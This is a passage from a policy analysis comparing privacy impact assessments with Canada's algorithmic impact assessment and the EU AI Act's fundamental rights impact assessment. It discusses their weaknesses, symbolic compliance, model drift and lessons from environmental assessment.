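| Trigger | New or substantially changed technology that handles identifiable information | Use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | Automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions | First use of certain high-risk AI, mainly by public bodies, lenders and insurers |
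| Assessor | The agency | The organisation, with advice from any data protection officer | The department | The deployer |
| Outside review | No single body with authority over it | The regulator, if a high risk remains | Peer review at Levels II to IV | An authority gets the form but need not reply |
| Publication | Usually | Not required | Final result, before launch | A summary, for most public bodies only |
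| Consultation | Little beyond public notice | "Where appropriate" | Earns points | Not required |
| Sanction | Possible penalties under other laws | Fine of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | Measures within government | Left to each country |
| Power to change the system | The agency itself | The organisation, though the regulator can enforce the law | The score triggers safeguards, and senior officials or ministers can refuse at the top two levels | The deployer itself |

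The entries on American PIAs draw partly on Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021), which compares impact assessments in five fields. It lists consultation as mandatory for DPIAs, but Article 35 of the GDPR requires controllers to seek the views of data subjects only "where appropriate".

The next table lists the weaknesses that researchers and auditors have found in privacy assessments and shows what the AI rules do about each. For the FRIA, "worsens" means the rule is weaker than the DPIA rule.

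| Weakness | Canada's AIA | The EU's FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts too late | Partly mends: first version due when design starts | Keeps: due before first use, often after purchase |
| Assessors think about risks to the organisation | Mends on paper: asks about effects on people | Mends on paper, unless the deployer copies a poor DPIA |
| Organisations mark their own work | Keeps, apart from peer review | Keeps |
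| Reports stay private | Mends | Partly mends |
| Affected people have no say | Keeps | Worsens: no duty to ask them |
| Staff can decide that a project is exempt | Keeps | Worsens: the provider can decide too |
| Nobody follows up | Partly mends: scheduled reviews | Worsens: updates depend on the deployer's own view |
| Regulators rarely act | Keeps, so far | Worsens: no fine in the act's own list |
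| Every organisation uses its own form | Mends | Mends |
| Nobody lists the projects that need an assessment | Keeps: the AI register doesn't show which systems need one | Partly mends: public bodies must register their systems |

Canada's rules fix more of the weaknesses of privacy impact assessments than the EU's do, although the record of the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) could improve if countries set serious penalties. A deployer that also has to do a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must still follow the stricter rules for the DPIA.

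Of the features in the table, the power to withhold money, a contract or approval matters more than a common form. A common form makes assessments easier to compare, but where an assessment seems to have changed a system, somebody could usually withhold one of those things. Canada provides for this power at its top two impact levels, but Article 27 of the EU AI Act doesn't. The American memorandum M-25-21 is stronger than both as written, because it requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks the required safeguards.

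Exemptions may be the hardest weakness to fix, because every rule needs limits on what it covers. According to Data & Society, Canada's defence department decided that it didn't need an AIA for software it used to make hiring more diverse, because the software didn't make the final decision about a candidate. American agencies later made much the same argument about AI that wasn't the "principal basis" for a decision.

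### The same people and the same incentives

Many of the people who will write FRIAs already write DPIAs. Wairimu and colleagues asked privacy professionals how the AI Act might affect their work, and 16 of the 20 who discussed it thought new rules could change how they do DPIAs. A few expected no change, because the GDPR already makes them assess risky uses of personal data. If organisations build FRIAs on their DPIA routine, as several interviewees suggested, they will probably bring the same habits to FRIAs.

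Copying will carry some faults over directly. If half of all deployers copied the risk section of a DPIA into their FRIA, and 47% of those DPIAs had no adequate assessment of risks to rights, as was true of the ones from the EU bodies, about 23% of FRIAs would be inadequate for that reason alone.

The incentives are also much the same, since finding a serious risk means extra work and delay whether the risk is a data leak or a biased ranking. Better questions in the template do little to change these incentives. Wairimu and colleagues conclude that the quality of an assessment depends less on the template than on whether the organisation builds the assessment into its decisions. If they are right, an organisation that files its DPIAs away unread will do the same with its FRIAs.

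This reasoning works best for weaknesses that come from how organisations behave, such as late starts and forgotten recommendations. PIAs also have a problem specific to their subject, because harm to privacy is hard to see. There is less reason to expect that problem to carry over, since some of the harm from AI is easier to measure.

### Scores, notices and error rates

Outsiders will be able to check more about AI assessments than they could about most PIAs. Anyone can read the score of a Canadian system, and the immigration lawyer William Tao has shown that a detailed AIA can be useful to the people a system affects. A department that expects lawyers to read its answers has reason to write them carefully, but also to keep the score low.

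Research on DPIAs has been held back by the difficulty of collecting them, which the FRIA's notice to a national authority could solve. The EDPS had to ask EU bodies for their DPIAs because nobody sends it a full set. With a few exceptions, an AI authority will receive every FRIA that deployers complete, and it could read a random sample each year. But it will receive nothing from deployers that skip the duty. It could look for them by comparing its files with the EU database, but banks and insurers don't have to register there.

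The best reason to expect more from AI assessments is that an assessor can test some of a system's effects before it harms anyone. The careful official in the housing benefit example tried the software on old claims and found that it would have needlessly delayed 15% of the 2,000 claimants with irregular earnings and 2.5% of the other 8,000. The 95% confidence intervals are about 13.4% to 16.6% and 2.2% to 2.8%, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

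In the water meter example, a year of burglary figures from 400 homes couldn't separate a real improvement from luck. Here, the city has an answer after one afternoon with old records, and it can run the same test on the next version. Some organisations already work this way. One professional interviewed by Wairimu and colleagues described using one team to attack AI systems and another to defend them, to find risks to people's rights.

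Testing a system's error rate, however, only reveals harm caused by errors. Data & Society points out that a system can also do harm when it works as intended. For example, face recognition that never misidentifies anyone may still deter some people from attending a protest.

More testing doesn't always bring agreement. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses software to help staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate, and Data & Society considers it arguably the most thoroughly audited algorithm in any American public agency. One audit checked whether its predictions were equally good for different racial groups. Two ethicists judged the software partly on the assumption that a high score would lead to help for the family. The researcher Virginia Eubanks talked to families and found that some avoided asking for help because every contact with the agency could raise their score,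 which an assessor who looked only at accuracy would have missed.

The ability to test therefore helps most with harms that somebody has already thought of and can count. For those harms, the record of PIAs probably understates how well AI assessments could work. Cities may not run the tests, though, since Article 27 doesn't expressly require them.

### What may be harder with AI

A FRIA has to cover many rights at once, and they can't be measured in a common unit. Data & Society describes an easier kind of assessment from Menlo Park, California, which had to decide in 2016 whether to allow a large development. Consultants estimated the development's costs and revenue for the city, so the council could compare effects on schools and policing in dollars. The benefits office can't compare harms this way. If it could halve needless delays by reading every claimant's bank transactions, it would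 reduce one harm and create another, and there would be no formula for deciding whether that was worthwhile.

Privacy professionals struggle with such choices even when they have only data protection to consider. Nine of the 25 whom Wairimu and colleagues asked about trade-offs said they assess them. One had never done so and thought it would only add to the burden.

Systems bought from outside suppliers were already difficult to assess, and AI makes this harder. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) say in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that harm from algorithms is hard to assess partly because it can result from several separately managed systems acting together. Suppose one supplier's model reads a claimant's payslip, another matches it to tax records and a third ranks the claim. If each is right 95% of the time, their errors are unrelated and any error spoils the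 result, the chain is right 0.95³, or about 86%, of the time. Claimants would then face an error rate of about 14%, even if each supplier truthfully reported a rate of 5%.

The city can measure the 14% if it tests the whole chain, but it may not learn which supplier to complain to. Few cities also have the bargaining power the Dutch government had with Microsoft.

Models that change after the assessment may be the most serious of these difficulties. Privacy assessments go out of date too, but usually because of something a person decided. When Wairimu and colleagues asked about reviews, interviewees mentioned triggers such as a new vendor, which a privacy officer has some chance of hearing about, or a significant change in how the organisation uses data.

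An AI system can change without a decision like that. An essay from the American Social Science Research Council describes feedback between people and algorithms that changes the algorithm without further work from engineers. The benefits software could change this way if it retrains on the mistakes officials find. Officials check only the claims it flags, so they find mistakes mostly among people with irregular earnings. The software would then learn to flag more of those people, while mistakes in unflagged claims would never enter its data. After two years the city's FRIA might no longer describe the software accurately, even though city staff had followed the same procedure throughout.

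Neither Canada's nor the EU's rules on updates would reliably catch this drift. Requiring the test to be repeated every year on that year's claims would catch it with little extra work.

### Compliance on paper

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how employers responded to anti-discrimination law offers one explanation for why organisations might do a legally required assessment badly. Anti-discrimination law left open what employers had to do, so they set up diversity offices, complaints procedures and training courses. Judges then began to treat these as signs that an employer was obeying the law, even where they did little for workers.

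This is symbolic compliance. Edelman also called it legal endogeneity, because the organisations subject to the law end up deciding what it means. Data & Society lists it among the ways impact assessments fail. A regulator lets companies choose how to demonstrate compliance, and they gradually take over its job of deciding what a good assessment is.

Much of the privacy record carries over to AI assessments. Inspectors general rated the PIA process as satisfactory at most American agencies, though critics found that many of the PIAs lacked substance. The same could happen with FRIAs if an authority checks only that a city has answered every question, not whether the answers are true.

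This theory faces good objections. The Spanish regulator fined Aena at least partly because the company's assessment was inadequate, so the regulator didn't accept the existence of a document as proof of compliance. Committed staff can also make real use of an office that might otherwise be for show, as Kelly did at the Department of Homeland Security. The theory is also hard to refute as it stands, because an assessment that changes nothing supports it, and a supporter can call one that changes something an exception.

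If compliance is mainly symbolic, FRIAs should become longer and more complete over the years while the gap between 15% and 2.5% stays the same.

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts much of this pessimism but still supports AI impact assessments. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), he distinguishes two goals. One is to make developers think about harm early enough to design a better system. The other is to record their decisions and tests so that policymakers can write better rules later.

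Selbst expects assessments to improve design only in organisations that feel some social obligation. Others want to avoid liability and protect their profits, and they have enough discretion to undermine the duty to assess. But the records can be valuable even if many firms comply poorly. Imagine that 100 lenders assess their credit software and 70 hand in empty phrases. The other 30 explain that they stopped using postcodes after finding that postcodes disadvantaged recent immigrants. A regulator could learn enough from those 30 to restrict the use of postcodes by all 100.

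Homeland Security and the State Department worked under the same PIA law and got very different results, which fits Selbst's expectation about motivation. The experience with DPIAs is less encouraging about the records, since most stay in the organisation's own files, where policymakers learn nothing from them. Selbst's second goal therefore depends on somebody collecting and reading the documents. It also depends on the candid firms having the same problems as the others, but the 30 lenders may have been candid because they had few problems to disclose.

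Selbst also writes mainly about private firms, whereas Canada's duty falls on government departments, and many of the deployers that need a FRIA are public bodies. I expect similar results in the public sector because, although these bodies have no profit to protect, they have budgets and launch dates, and a minister may already have promised the system.

Data & Society focuses less on motives than on who can demand a change. It borrows a definition of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens, in which an "actor" must explain its conduct to a "forum" that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An assessment fails by this standard if one organisation is both actor and forum, or if the forum has no power.

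Data & Society judged in 2021 that Canada's AIA failed the test because departments answered fixed questions about themselves. Later changes to the rules on publication and peer review have brought the AIA closer to passing. The FRIA has a separate forum in the national authority, but Article 27 doesn't require the authority to ask any questions.

The definition helps identify what a rule lacks, but it has had little testing. Data & Society developed its framework from laws, sample reports and histories of each field, and didn't measure whether people suffer less harm where a strong forum exists. Watkins and colleagues, who drew on the same research, acknowledge a lack of evidence on whether AI impact assessments will be effective, or even desirable. The Dutch case also suggests that a forum needn't be a public authority, since Microsoft answered to a customer.

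### More than fifty years of environmental assessment

Environmental impact assessment can help show whether the evidence improves with time. The United States has required it for major federal projects since 1970, and by Data & Society's standard it is much stronger than any assessment in the tables above. A developer that needs a federal permit has to satisfy the agency granting it. The public can read the assessment and comment on it, and opponents can challenge it in court. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the Dakota Access oil pipeline to shut down because its environmental review was inadequate, though an appeals court later allowed the pipeline to keep operating.

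Environmental assessors also have better methods than AI assessors. When a company wanted to drill gas wells on public land in Wyoming in 2014, its consultants sent people to record the state of the soil, water and wildlife. They compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling, and drew on decades of research into how land responds to gas wells. An ecologist could measure the same stream years later. A FRIA requires no such baseline, and AI assessors have far less research to draw on.

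Even so, researchers still disagree about how well environmental assessment works. In 2004, more than thirty years after the American law took effect, Cashmore and colleagues published an article on the subject titled "The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness". Watkins and colleagues cite Taylor's classic study of how the process can help development projects go ahead, although Congress meant it to balance competing interests. Scholars of environmental racism have found assessments that overlooked harm to the people living closest to a dangerous site.

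Environmental assessments are hard to evaluate partly because measuring a stream shows the effect of the gas wells, not of the assessment. Isolating the assessment's effect requires a comparison with similar wells that had no assessment, and such comparisons are scarce where the law covers every major project. Longer experience has given environmental assessors better data on harm and stronger powers to prevent it, but how much of the prevention is due to the assessment remains unsettled. AI assessments could reach the same point sooner, because a city can rerun old claims through new software in an afternoon, while an ecologist has to wait for fish populations to recover.
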